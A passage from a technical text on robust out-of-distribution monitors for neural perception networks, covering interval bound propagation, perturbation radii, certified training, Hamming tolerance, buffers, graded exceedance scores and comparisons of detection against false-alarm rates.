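### Where to apply the perturbation

If $k_p = 0$, $\Delta$ has a physical meaning. An engineer can photograph the same scene several times, measure how many grey levels the pixels vary by, and set $\Delta$ accordingly. But IBP must then propagate the bounds through every layer up to $k$, and they become looser with each one.

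Perturbing a later layer leaves fewer layers for the bounds to cross. If only one affine layer and its ReLU remain, IBP gives each neuron's exact range, and the enlargement is little more than a fixed buffer. But $\Delta$ becomes less meaningful, because a distance of 0.2 between neuron values does not correspond to any particular change in the image. Two very different inputs can even have the same values at a hidden layer. In the small network, this happens with $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(-9, 11)$, so their distance is zero when $k_p = 1$.

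A guarantee at layer $k_p$ becomes a guarantee about pixels if we can bound how far a change in the pixels moves that layer. Suppose that for every training input $v$, every input $v'$ with pixels within $\varepsilon$ of those of $v$ satisfies

$$|\mathcal{G}^{k_p}_j(v') - \mathcal{G}^{k_p}_j(v)| \le \Delta \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, d_{k_p}.$$

Then Lemma 1 rules out a warning on any input within $\varepsilon$ of the training data. In a ReLU network, a simple sufficient condition uses the product of the absolute weights:

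$$\varepsilon \cdot \max_j \big(|W^{(k_p)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|\,\mathbf{1}\big)_j \le \Delta .$$

Running tighter bound propagation from each training input up to layer $k_p$ may allow a larger $\varepsilon$. In the small network with $k_p = 1$, the entries in each row of $|W^{(1)}|$ add up to 2, so $\Delta = 0.2$ at the hidden layer covers $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at the input. The intervals for $z_1$ and $z_2$ extend 0.4 to either side, as they do when IBP starts from the input with a radius of 0.1.

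This works well only because both hidden neurons have the same scale. If we multiply the incoming weights of $h_2$ by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function, but a pixel change of 0.1 can now move $h_2$ by 2 instead of 0.2. With $\Delta = 0.2$, the guarantee then covers only pixel changes up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$. To cover changes of 0.1 again, we need $\Delta = 2$, which also lets $h_1$ vary by 2, ten times more than necessary. The intervals for $z_1$ and $z_2$ then extend 2.2 to either side.

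Cheng defines $\Delta$ as one number for the whole layer, which is reasonable for pixels because they share a scale. At a hidden layer, a separate radius $\Delta_j$ for each neuron is better, and the proof of Lemma 1 still holds. In the rescaled network, radii of 0.2 for $h_1$ and 2 for $h_2$ restore the original intervals. If engineers don't need a pixel guarantee, they could make each $\Delta_j$ proportional to the spread of that neuron's values over the training data.

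They can then measure how large the radius would have to be. For each validation image, they compute the distance at layer $k_p$ to the nearest training image, after dividing each neuron's value by its spread. This distance is the smallest radius at which Lemma 1 covers that image. Plotting the share of covered images against the radius would show whether any useful radius covers a worthwhile share. The plot only estimates coverage for future images, but they can use it to choose $\Delta$.

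### Treating brightness as a single change

A neighbourhood with radius $\Delta$ allows every pixel to change independently, but when a cloud covers the sun, most pixels darken together. To cover a brightness change of 20 grey levels, the neighbourhood must also contain every pattern of noise up to 20 grey levels, and the bounds have to allow for all of these patterns.

The alternative is to describe the change by one number. *VerifIoU* (2024), which verifies networks that locate objects, adds the same constant to every pixel to model brightness and multiplies the whole image by a factor to model contrast. Its brightness constants are small, up to 0.002 for handwritten digits and 0.02 for images of runways. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, 0.02 is about five grey levels.

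Existing programs can handle brightness changes without new theory. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) places an extra layer in front of the network that takes the image and one additional neuron $b$ as inputs and adds $b$ to every pixel. Bounding $b$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ covers all brightness changes up to $\beta$. Letting each input pixel also vary within a small radius adds independent noise, and the combination is more realistic than either change alone.

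For IBP, it matters how this extra layer enters the calculation. If IBP processes it separately, it passes on an interval of radius $\beta$ for every pixel and forgets that the pixels move together. But the extra layer and the network's first layer are both affine, so they can be merged into one. The radius at neuron $i$, before the ReLU, is then

$$\beta\,\Big|\sum_j W^{(1)}_{ij}\Big| \quad \text{instead of} \quad \beta \sum_j \big|W^{(1)}_{ij}\big| .$$

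Positive and negative weights cancel in the first expression, so for $d$ independent Gaussian weights with mean zero it is smaller on average by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. This factor is 28 for a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of a digit image, but only about 5 for a filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. With the filter, a brightness change of 50 grey levels would widen the first intervals about as much as independent changes of 10. Trained weights are not random, and for a neuron that responds to overall brightness, the first expression is no smaller.

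In the small network, a brightness change adds $b$ to both inputs, so $x_1 - x_2$ and therefore $h_2$ stay the same. For the training input $(1.0, 0.5)$ and $\beta = 0.1$, IBP with the merged layer gives $z_1 \in [0.8, 1.2]$ and $z_2 \in [0.1, 0.5]$. Both intervals are exact and half as wide as those for independent changes.

Contrast works the same way here, because each training image is fixed and the result depends linearly on the contrast factor. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* also has to fix either the image or the factor, because most verifiers accept only linear operations.

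Splitting is also practical when there is only one parameter to split. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) checks brightness changes by halving the intervals of all pixels together, so each cut doubles the number of pieces once instead of once per pixel. In the small network, ten such pieces narrow the IBP interval for $z_1$ from $[0.6, 1.4]$ to $[0.78, 1.22]$, even without the merged layer.

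The same approach extends to nonlinear changes, such as rotation. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) cuts a range of rotation angles into pieces, encloses each piece in a box, and verifies more images as the number of pieces grows. With rotations of up to 40 degrees in 200 pieces, it proved 82.1% of the pieces but only 15% of the images, because an image is verified only if all its pieces are proved. A monitor would avoid this problem because it merges the bounds of all the pieces, so a loose piece only makes the record somewhat larger.

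The guarantee depends on the perturbation set. A monitor built from brightness changes never warns on a training image that is uniformly brightened or darkened by up to $\beta$, but the guarantee doesn't cover a shadow across half the road or pixels that saturate at the top of the camera's range. Adding some independent noise to the set covers small deviations of this kind. This again widens the bounds by a sum of absolute weights, but with a much smaller radius.

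### Training a network for tighter bounds

So far the network has been fixed, but engineers who can still train it can also make its bounds tight. Certified training does this by including the bounds in the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the loss on each image, whereas early forms of certified training minimise an upper bound on the loss over the image's whole neighbourhood, usually computed with IBP. Bounds tighter than IBP's worked less well in training because they change less smoothly with the weights.

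Newer methods mix the bounds with deliberately perturbed images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, builds on one that computes the loss from

$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{margins at a perturbed image} \;+\; \alpha \times \text{IBP lower bounds on the margins},$$

where a margin is the lead of the correct class over another class, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the bounds receive. De Palma adds a second network as a teacher, trained only on perturbed images. The new network, the student, must imitate the teacher's feature vector just before the output layer. If $t_j$ is the teacher's value of neuron $j$ and $[l_j, u_j]$ is the student's IBP interval, the added penalty for $\alpha = 1$ is

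$$\sum_j \max\big\{(l_j - t_j)^2,\ (u_j - t_j)^2\big\} .$$

This penalty is small only if every interval is narrow and close to the teacher's value. It therefore acts directly on the perturbation estimate at a layer where engineers often place a monitor. For smaller $\alpha$, the penalty moves the ends of each interval towards the student's value at the perturbed image, so the interval's width affects the penalty less.

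The table compares the two networks. An answer is certified if a verifier has proved it correct throughout the neighbourhood. Certification was tested on the first 500 images of each set. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and the other two sets have many more classes.

| Images and radius | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy | Student's certified answers | Teacher's certified answers |
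|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.6% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.1% | 78.2% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.8% | 47.2% | 32.6% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 28.2% | 40.3% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

The student loses 3 to 23 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, imitating the teacher raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and the share of certified answers from 63.5% to 64.4%. But few makers of perception systems would give up 7 points of accuracy to tolerate a change of two grey levels.

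The certified shares are also a poor guide to how wide the IBP intervals stored by a monitor would be. The verifier had up to ten minutes per image and could split unstable neurons into cases. The recent gains in accuracy came partly from giving IBP less weight during training and relying on such verifiers afterward, so a network with many certified answers can still have wide IBP intervals.

A less compute-intensive approach trains the neurons to behave consistently, without computing bounds during training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, call a neuron consistent if it is active at both of two neighbouring inputs or inactive at both. For each training image, they search for the nearby image at which the fewest neurons keep their state, and train the network so that more of them do. The count of consistent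 neurons gives no usable gradient, so they replace it with the cosine similarity between each layer's values for the two images. They give small layers more weight, because strict consistency requirements on large middle layers would limit what the network can learn.

On handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues compared this method with two kinds of adversarial training and an earlier method that stabilises ReLUs using their bounds. In the largest network, with 1.9 million parameters, 52.5% of the neurons were stable at a radius of 0.3, compared with at most 0.1% for the other methods. At a radius of 0.2, α,β-CROWN verified 46.3% of the images, compared with at most 2.3% for the others. At 0.3, it verified no images for any method.

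Accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 99.3% for the best alternative. Combining consistency training with another method sometimes lowered accuracy by more. In one smaller network, adding it to the earlier ReLU method raised the share of verified images at a radius of 0.3 by 72 points but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. In another small network, adding it to one of the adversarial methods lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and did not improve the verified share.

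For an on-off monitor with thresholds at zero, an unstable neuron is a don't-care bit, so the share of unstable neurons is also the share of don't-care bits. If the monitored layer has 40 neurons and matches the average of the large network, a radius of 0.3 gives 19 don't-care bits per training image, and each image adds about half a million words to the record. With the other methods, practically every bit would be a don't-care bit, and the monitor would never warn. At a radius of 0.1, where 92.1% of the neurons were stable, each image would have about three don't-care bits.

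Such a monitor would not necessarily detect more unfamiliar images. Both kinds of training make the network less sensitive near its training data, but neither trains it to respond differently to unfamiliar images. The feature vectors of those images might also move closer to those of the training data, which would cancel the benefit of a smaller record. De Palma and Liu and colleagues evaluate accuracy, robustness and verification, but do not use a monitor. Cheng found that some of his monitors raised hardly any warnings and suggests training networks for "better monitorability" as future work.

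## What the enlargement costs in detection

A robust monitor never warns on an input that the ordinary monitor accepts, as long as both use the same network, layer, thresholds and training data. Every training input $v$ belongs to its own neighbourhood, so its perturbation estimate satisfies

$$l_j \le \mathcal{G}^k_j(v) \le u_j .$$

The lowest $l_j$ is therefore no higher than the lowest training value, and the highest $u_j$ is no lower than the highest, so the robust box contains the ordinary one. In an on-off monitor, a neuron gets a fixed bit only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, and the training value lies on that side too. The ordinary word therefore always matches the word with don't-care bits. The same argument works for two-bit codes. If $A$ is the ordinary accepted set and $A_R$ the robust one, then

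$$A \subseteq A_R .$$

The enlargement therefore cannot increase either false alarms or detections. The two monitors disagree only on the margin, the part of $A_R$ outside $A$. The enlargement is worthwhile if familiar images land in the margin much more often than unfamiliar ones, but the proof does not establish how often either happens.

Loose bounds widen the margin without strengthening the guarantee. In the small network with $\Delta = 0.1$, the input $(0.82, 0.45)$ differs from the nearest training input by 0.18 in one coordinate, so Lemma 1 doesn't cover it. It produces $z = (0.90, -0.06)$. The box built from exact bounds rejects this vector because $z_2$ must be at least 0.1, but the IBP box accepts it because its lower limit is −0.1. The on-off monitors differ in the same way, since the input's word is 10, which is in the IBP record {10, 11} but not in the exact record {11}. If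 this input came from outside the operating conditions, the monitors built with IBP would miss it, while those built with exact bounds would detect it.

### The race-track test

Cheng measured the effect on a laboratory race track, with a network that turns camera images into visual waypoints for the car. He added scenes with darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, none of which were in the training data. In the best case, the ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images and flagged the new scenes at a substantially higher rate. Robust monitors lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.125%, while the detection rate stayed "roughly the same".

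If that is accurate, the margin removed four fifths of the false alarms and hardly any of the detections. This is plausible for these scenes, because turning off the lights should move a feature vector much further than the slight changes in daylight that caused the false alarms. The result is weaker evidence about subtler departures, such as a worn lane marking or a thin film of water on the lens.

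Cheng gives no detection rates, so "roughly the same" could mean a loss of several percentage points. He also leaves out $\Delta$, the perturbed layer, the type of monitor and the number of images. The two false-alarm rates could come from five and one false alarms among 800 images, or from 50 and 10 among 8,000. With one false alarm among 800 independent images, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 0.7%, higher than the rate measured for the ordinary monitor. With 10 among 8,000, it extends to only 0.23%.

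Even a false-warning rate of 0.125% is high for driving. At ten frames a second, it produces 45 false warnings an hour, compared with 223 at 0.62%.

Some of Cheng's monitors had no false alarms but seldom warned about anything. He doesn't say whether these were robust monitors or how large their $\Delta$ was, but they show that a low false-alarm rate is easy to reach if detection doesn't matter. The most serious gap in the test is therefore that Cheng doesn't compare robust and ordinary monitors at the same false-alarm rate. His ordinary monitor raises five times as many false alarms as the robust one. An ordinary monitor with a simple buffer, also tuned to a false-alarm rate of 0.125%, might have detected just as much as the robust one.

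There appears to be no published replication. In their tutorial, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan cite the robust monitor for its two-bit codes but add no measurements of its false alarms or detections.

### Tolerating flipped bits

There is more data on an older enlargement that takes less computation. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka let their on-off monitor accept any word within a certain Hamming distance (the number of differing bits) of a recorded one. They want the record to be "abstract enough, but not too abstract", so they increase the distance step by step until a warning on a validation image is likely to coincide with a misclassification.

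The table gives their results from 2018. The last two columns convert the percentages into image counts, which come out as whole numbers if the digit set had 10,000 images and the stop-sign set had 240.

| Monitor | Tolerated flips | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network misclassified | Misclassified images flagged | Correctly classified images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 40 neurons | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 82 | 684 |
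| | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 44 | 157 |
| | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 19 | 41 |
| Stop sign, 21 neurons | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 8 | 71 |
| | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 7 | 29 |
| | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 7 | 10 |
| | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 6 | 5 |

As the enlargement grows, a warning becomes a more reliable sign of an error, but the monitor catches fewer errors. For digits, tolerating two flips removed 94% of the warnings on correctly classified images but also 77% of the warnings on misclassified ones, so the monitor caught 16% of the network's 119 errors instead of 69%. For the stop sign, tolerating three flips removed 93% of the unwanted warnings and lost only two of eight detections, although eight errors are too few to generalise from. All of these images came from the intended operating conditions, so the table doesn't show how many unfamiliar scenes the monitors would have missed.

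Hamming distance treats every neuron alike, whereas a perturbation estimate identifies the neurons that can change. Suppose that bound propagation leaves 10 don't-care bits among 40 neurons for one training input. The robust monitor then adds at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ words to its record. To cover the same words, a Hamming monitor must tolerate ten flips, because one of the 1,024 words differs from the training word in all ten of those bits. But it will then accept ten flips anywhere, and the number of words it adds is

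$$\sum_{i=0}^{10} \binom{40}{i} = 1{,}221{,}246{,}132 .$$

That is about 1.2 million times as many words, all for a single training input.

In practice nobody would tolerate ten flips. Tolerating two adds 821 words, slightly fewer than the robust monitor's 1,024, but only 56 of them are in both sets. The other 765 each contain at least one flip that the bounds rule out for any perturbation within $\Delta$. The two-flip monitor may still remove most false alarms if a typical change in lighting flips only one or two of the ten bits. It needs no bounds and no choice of $\Delta$, but it cannot guarantee that no alarm is raised when three bits flip at once.

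### Buffers

For min-max monitors, the cheap alternative is a buffer, and in one case it coincides with the robust monitor. Suppose the monitored layer is affine and the perturbation is applied just before it, so $k_p = k - 1$. Each input to the layer can change by up to $\Delta$, so neuron $j$ can change by up to

$$\Delta\, s_j, \qquad s_j = \sum_i |W^{(k)}_{ji}| .$$

This number doesn't depend on the training input. Every estimate extends the same distance beyond its own feature vector, and after merging, the limits of the robust monitor are simply

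$$L_j - \Delta\, s_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad U_j + \Delta\, s_j ,$$

where $L_j$ and $U_j$ are the limits of the ordinary monitor. Engineers can compute the sums $s_j$ once and skip bound propagation altogether. Any test of robust monitors with $k_p = k-1$ on an affine layer is therefore a test of buffers.

To give the same guarantee, a constant buffer must be at least $\Delta$ times the largest $s_j$. If one of 84 neurons has $s_j = 10$ and the rest have $s_j = 2$, the constant buffer is five times as wide as necessary for the other 83.

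Buffers can also cover perturbations of the input. In a ReLU network, neuron $j$ gets a buffer of $\Delta R_j$ on each side, where $R = |W^{(k)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|\,\mathbf{1}$ is the same product of absolute weights used in the fast runtime check. The resulting box contains the IBP box, so Lemma 1 also holds for it. IBP gives a smaller box only where a ReLU stays inactive and blocks part of the perturbation. How much smaller depends on the network, and this reduction may be the main practical reason to run IBP on each training input instead of multiplying the weight matrices once.

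### Samples instead of bounds

Another option is to create perturbed copies of every training image, run the network on them and record the results like any other training data. This doesn't prove robustness, since the copies are only a sample of the neighbourhood. But the network actually produced every recorded value, so the record lies inside the one built from exact bounds, and the monitor detects at least as much as one that uses those bounds.

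The difference can be large. Consider a neuron that adds up 784 pixels with weights of equal size $w$ and arbitrary signs. If every pixel changes independently and uniformly between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, the neuron's value has a standard deviation of

$$w\,\Delta\,\sqrt{784/3} \approx 16\, w\,\Delta ,$$

whereas the worst case is $784\,w\,\Delta$. Among 1,000 random copies of an image, the largest change is typically about $52\,w\,\Delta$, or 7% of the worst case. To reach half of the worst case, three quarters of the pixels could change by the full $\Delta$ in the direction that suits this neuron while the rest change by $\Delta$ in the other direction. Sensor noise practically never does this. An attacker can, and so can a lighting change that happens to match the neuron's weights.

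Sampling is therefore attractive if the only goal is to reduce false alarms from noise. It also works for anything a program can simulate, including rain, shadows and saturated pixels, which are awkward to describe with intervals. But it can be slow, since a thousand copies per image take a thousand runs of the network, while IBP takes about as long as two.

Samples can also show why detections are lost. Instead of drawing copies at random, engineers can use gradient ascent to search for the perturbation that pushes a neuron furthest, which gives a range close to the exact one but never wider. If an unfamiliar image falls inside the resulting box, exact bounds would have missed it too. If it falls outside this box but inside the IBP box, loose bounds probably caused the miss.

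### Growth in many dimensions

Small enlargements compound when a monitor covers many neurons. If each of 84 intervals becomes 5% wider, the volume of the box grows by a factor of $1.05^{84} \approx 60$, so more than 98% of the new box lies outside the old one. If every interval doubles in width, the factor is about $2 \times 10^{25}$.

Volume overstates the loss in detection because unfamiliar images don't spread evenly through the space of feature vectors. As a rough model of detection, suppose an unfamiliar image has a 99% chance of falling inside each of the 84 intervals, independently of the others. The monitor then misses $0.99^{84}$, or 43%, of such images and detects 57%. If wider intervals raise 99% to 99.5%, detection falls to 34%. Correlations between real neurons weaken this effect, but an enlargement that looks negligible for each neuron can still eliminate a large share of the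 detections.

A single unusual training input can cause much of the enlargement. In a min-max monitor, the estimate that reaches furthest sets each limit. If 59,999 estimates extend 0.1 beyond their feature vectors and one extends 2, that one can move a limit by almost 2. It can still move the limit, though by less, if its feature vector lies well inside the box. On-off monitors are similarly sensitive. With 40 neurons, one input with 30 don't-care bits adds 1.07 billion words, while 60,000 inputs with 10 don't-care bits each add at most 61 million in total.

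Leaving such an input out would remove the guarantee for its neighbourhood. For min-max monitors, a better remedy is to run IBP on the whole training set, find the input that sets each limit, and recompute only that input's estimate with a tighter method. If another input then sets the limit, engineers can repeat the step. Every estimate stays sound, so Lemma 1 still holds. This takes little computation if a few outliers set the limits, but if thousands of estimates reach almost equally far, moving a limit noticeably may take thousands of slow recomputations.

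### Corners without training data

Most of the extra volume is far from any training input. Cheng, Wu and colleagues studied this problem for ordinary boxes by looking at their corners, the regions where every neuron is within a small distance of either its lower or its upper limit. They call a corner supported if it contains the feature vector of at least one training input.

A box over $d$ neurons has $2^d$ corners. With 40 neurons, that is about 1.1 trillion corners, and 60,000 training inputs can support at most one in 18 million. Cheng, Wu and colleagues use BDDs to find the unsupported corners because there are too many to list. They also discard any corner whose binary code is within a chosen Hamming distance of a training input's code.

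They then tested how networks classify feature vectors from such corners. For a digit classifier with 40 monitored neurons and a traffic-sign classifier with 84, they chose 1,000 unsupported corners, drew ten vectors from each and passed them to the layers after the monitored one. Vectors from many corners of the digit monitor received a high softmax score, which is usually read as the network's confidence. The monitor would accept an image with such a feature vector, and the network would classify it with high confidence.

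It is less clear whether images like this exist. Cheng, Wu and colleagues used gradient descent to change training images until their feature vectors fell into a given corner. In one case, the altered image of a 1 landed in a corner and the network classified it as a 4. When they defined the corners more narrowly, they often had difficulty finding such images, but they point out that only formal verification could prove a corner unreachable. An unreachable corner causes no missed detections, however large it is.

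Enlarging the box makes its corners emptier. In the small network, the ordinary box $[0.6, 1.0] \times [0.3, 0.7]$ has a training vector at two of its four corners. The robust box from exact bounds, $[0.4, 1.2] \times [0.1, 0.9]$, leaves a gap of 0.2 between every limit and the nearest training value, so a corner region contains no training vector unless it is at least 0.2 wide. These corners are reachable. For example, the input $(1.3, 0.6)$ produces exactly $(1.2, 0.9)$, and its distance from each of the two training inputs is three times the distance the guarantee covers.

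Cheng, Wu and colleagues change the network rather than the box, retraining the layers after the monitored one so that vectors from unsupported corners get an equal score for every class. For the digit classifier, the average score on these vectors fell to one tenth, the level of pure guessing, and accuracy on test images hardly changed (from 98.8% to 98.84%). A low score can then serve as a second warning when the monitor does not raise one. With a robust monitor, engineers would have to exclude from the retraining every corner that overlaps a perturbation estimate. Otherwise, retraining could also lower the scores for slightly perturbed training images, which the enlarged box was meant to accept.

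### Grading the distance to the box

All the enlargements so far move the edge of the accepted set and then treat everything outside it alike. Yahiaoui and colleagues keep tight boxes and measure how far outside them an input falls. If $x_j$ is the value of neuron $j$, its exceedance is

$$d_j = \max(L_j - x_j,\ x_j - U_j,\ 0) .$$

They propose two scores. The exceedance count is the number of neurons with $d_j > 0$, and the exceedance distance is the sum of all $d_j$. If a class has several boxes, the monitor uses the lowest score. It warns if that score is above a threshold, which engineers can change without rebuilding the boxes.

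The two scores, count and distance, can rank inputs differently. In the small network's ordinary box, $(0.82, 0.45)$ violates one limit by 0.36, while $(1.25, 0.55)$ violates two limits by 0.1 each. The second input is more suspicious by count, but the first is more suspicious by distance.

A constant buffer is a threshold on the largest $d_j$, so all neurons can exceed their limits by the full buffer at once. A threshold of the same size on the sum of the $d_j$ limits the neurons' total excess to that amount, which makes the accepted set much smaller in high dimensions.

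Grading makes it possible to use many small boxes. Yahiaoui and colleagues split each class into about as many groups as the square root of its number of training images. For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, this gives 70 boxes of about 71 images each. By the symmetry argument for finite training sets, a new image of the same kind has up to a $2/72$ chance of falling outside each interval of such a box. With 512 monitored values, it would violate up to 14 limits on average. A monitor that warns at the first violation would be useless, but one that counts violations can treat 14 as normal and 60 as suspicious. On CIFAR-100, however, which has only 500 training images per class, more groups slightly reduced the detection of images similar to the training data, which Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute to noisy extremes.

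They compared their scores with those of other detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. The unfamiliar images were either clearly different from the training data or similar to it. The last column gives the other detectors' best result in each comparison.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Exceedance distance | Best graded box score | Best other detector |
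|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | clearly different | 95.2% | 95.2% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 90.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | clearly different | 91.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | similar | 74.3% | 78.6% | 81.4% |

Graded boxes can therefore compete with much more elaborate detectors, although they don't always beat them. But the benchmark's conditions are far from those on a road. Catching 95% of the clearly different images on CIFAR-10 with the exceedance distance meant also flagging 17.6% of the familiar ones, about 140 times Cheng's false-alarm rate. The comparison also leaves out hard-edged boxes, so it doesn't show how much grading improves on simply enlarging the boxes.

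A graded score can keep the guarantee. If engineers build the boxes from perturbation estimates, every input within $\Delta$ of a training input scores zero, as long as the monitor checks a record containing that training input's estimate. Any threshold then preserves Lemma 1. This fails for the best-performing scores on ImageNet-1K because they average over all classes, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities, and an input close to a training image scores zero for its own class but usually not for the others.

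An ordinary box can even provide a guarantee for every radius at once. In a ReLU network, an input at pixel distance $\varepsilon$ from some training input can exceed that input's value at neuron $j$, and therefore the box, by at most $\varepsilon R_j$. Turning this around gives

$$\varepsilon \ \ge\ \max_j \frac{d_j}{R_j} .$$

The right-hand side is a graded score that gives a proven minimum distance from the input to the training set. For $(0.82, 0.45)$, the exceedance is 0.36 and $R_2$ is 4, so the input is at least $0.36/4 = 0.09$ away from every training input. The true distance to the nearest one is 0.18. In deep networks, $R_j$ is so large that the proven distance will usually be tiny, for the same reason that IBP bounds are loose.

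### A comparison at equal false-alarm rates

The detection lost to the guarantee is the difference in detection rate between the best monitor without a guarantee and a robust monitor, with both tuned to the same false-alarm rate. Henzinger and colleagues note that boxes are easy to enlarge by an absolute or relative amount, so engineers can tune an ordinary monitor this way. Detection rates are hard to compare when false-alarm rates differ. In one comparison in *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for designing and evaluating monitors, all monitors had to accept at least 70% of familiar images. One ended up close to that limit while the others accepted more, so their detection rates were measured at different false-alarm rates.

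A comparison on a perception network would include four versions of the ordinary monitor (with a constant buffer, with buffers proportional to $R_j$, with sampled perturbations, and with a graded score) and robust monitors built with IBP and with tighter bounds. Each monitor has one setting that controls its size, such as $\Delta$ or the width of the buffer. Varying that setting gives a curve of detections against false alarms, and the curves can be compared at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. The perturbation has to start several layers before the monitored one, because otherwise the robust monitor may be no different from an ordinary monitor with a buffer.

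Engineers would have to choose the settings on drives not used for the final measurement. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set such thresholds, warns that a monitor can separate safe from unsafe predictions well even when no one can find a good threshold in advance. The unfamiliar scenes should also vary in kind and degree, for example by including dusk as well as darkness. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan criticise their own tutorial for testing digit classifiers only on pictures of clothing.

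The test needs about 100,000 independent frames to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within about 20%, since that precision takes about 100 false alarms. At ten frames a second, a car records that many frames in less than three hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the recordings would have to cover many separate drives in different light.

If the robust monitor detects as much as the best buffer at the same false-alarm rate, the guarantee does not reduce detection. If it detects more, the bounds place the enlargement better than the buffer does. If it detects less with IBP but not with tighter bounds, the loss comes from IBP's overestimation, and computing tighter bounds before deployment can recover it.

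## Guaranteeing a warning instead of silence

Lemma 1 rules out warnings close to the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor warns about any unfamiliar input. The opposite guarantee is that the monitor warns on every input within some radius $\varepsilon$ of a given unfamiliar input, such as a photograph of a construction site on the track. Neither sensor noise nor an attacker can then remove the warning with changes within that radius.

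Testing alone is a poor substitute for this guarantee, because its results depend on the attack used. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) re-examined detectors that earlier work had presented as robust. Some of the earlier tests had attacked the classifier instead of the detector, and others had used very small changes to the input. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detectors directly, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, almost all the detectors did worse than random guessing.

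### One neuron outside the box

For a min-max monitor, the bounds from the earlier sections can certify a warning before deployment. Engineers take an image they know to be unfamiliar, propagate its neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$ to the monitored layer, and compare the intervals $[l_j, u_j]$ with the stored limits. If at least one neuron's whole interval lies outside its limits, the monitor is guaranteed to warn for every input in the neighbourhood. The runtime check uses the same condition for its "stably rejected" verdict.

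In the small network, the input $(0.5, 0.5)$ is unfamiliar and has $z_2 = -0.7$. Within a radius of $\varepsilon$, the exact upper bound on $z_2$ is $-0.7 + 2\varepsilon$, while IBP gives $-0.7 + 4\varepsilon$. The certificate holds as long as this bound stays below the stored lower limit. The table gives the radius up to which the certificate holds, with $\Delta = 0.1$ for the robust records.

| Record | Lower limit for $z_2$ | Certified radius with IBP | Certified radius with exact bounds |
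|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Robust, exact bounds | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Robust, IBP | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

Loose bounds weaken the guarantee both by enlarging the record and by widening the intervals around the unfamiliar input. No monitor that accepts its training data could guarantee a warning beyond a radius of 0.5, because the training input $(1.0, 0.5)$ is exactly that far from the unfamiliar input.

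The one-neuron test can also miss a valid certificate. For the unfamiliar input $(0.5, 1.0)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the second ReLU stays inactive, so $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[1.1, 1.9]$ and $z_2 = z_1 - 1.7$ lies in $[-0.6, 0.2]$. Both intervals overlap the robust box from exact bounds, $[0.4, 1.2] \times [0.1, 0.9]$, so the test cannot certify a warning. But $z_1$ is within its limits only when $z_2$ is at most −0.5, which is below the lower limit of 0.1 for $z_2$, so the monitor warns everywhere in the neighbourhood.

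A weighted sum of neurons can prove this. For any weights $c_j$, the monitor warns on the whole neighbourhood if

$$\min_{w} \sum_j c_j\, \mathcal{G}^k_j(w) \;>\; \sum_j \max(c_j L_j,\ c_j U_j),$$

where $w$ ranges over the neighbourhood. The right-hand side is the largest value the sum can take inside the box. With the weights 1 and −1, the left-hand side is $z_1 - z_2 = 1.7$ and the right-hand side is $1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1$. Any sound lower bound on the left-hand side will do, and symbolic propagation can bound such a sum directly.

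### Every reachable word must be absent

An on-off monitor accepts an arbitrary set of words, so one bit is rarely enough to guarantee a warning. A neuron that is certainly "on" for the unfamiliar image has probably also been "on" for many training images. The bounds turn the neighbourhood into a word with don't-care bits, and a warning is guaranteed only if the monitor's record contains none of the words that match it. A single match removes the guarantee, because the bounds don't rule out a perturbation that produces the matching word.

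For a robust record, this condition holds exactly when the unfamiliar image differs from every training image in at least one bit that is fixed for both. This is because two words with don't-care bits have no ordinary word in common only if one has a 0 at some position where the other has a 1, and any such position is enough. The neuron can be different for each training image, whereas the one-neuron test for a box needs a single neuron that separates the unfamiliar image from all of them.

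How often this works depends on the number of don't-care bits. As a rough model, suppose there are 60,000 stored words of 40 bits, the don't-care bits are in random positions, and the fixed bits are 0 or 1 at random. With exactly 10 don't-care bits in every word, an unfamiliar image has about a 1.4% chance of matching at least one stored word. With 20, it matches more than 100 on average, and the certificate is practically always lost. Real neurons are correlated, so matches are probably more common in practice.

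### Training for low confidence around unfamiliar images

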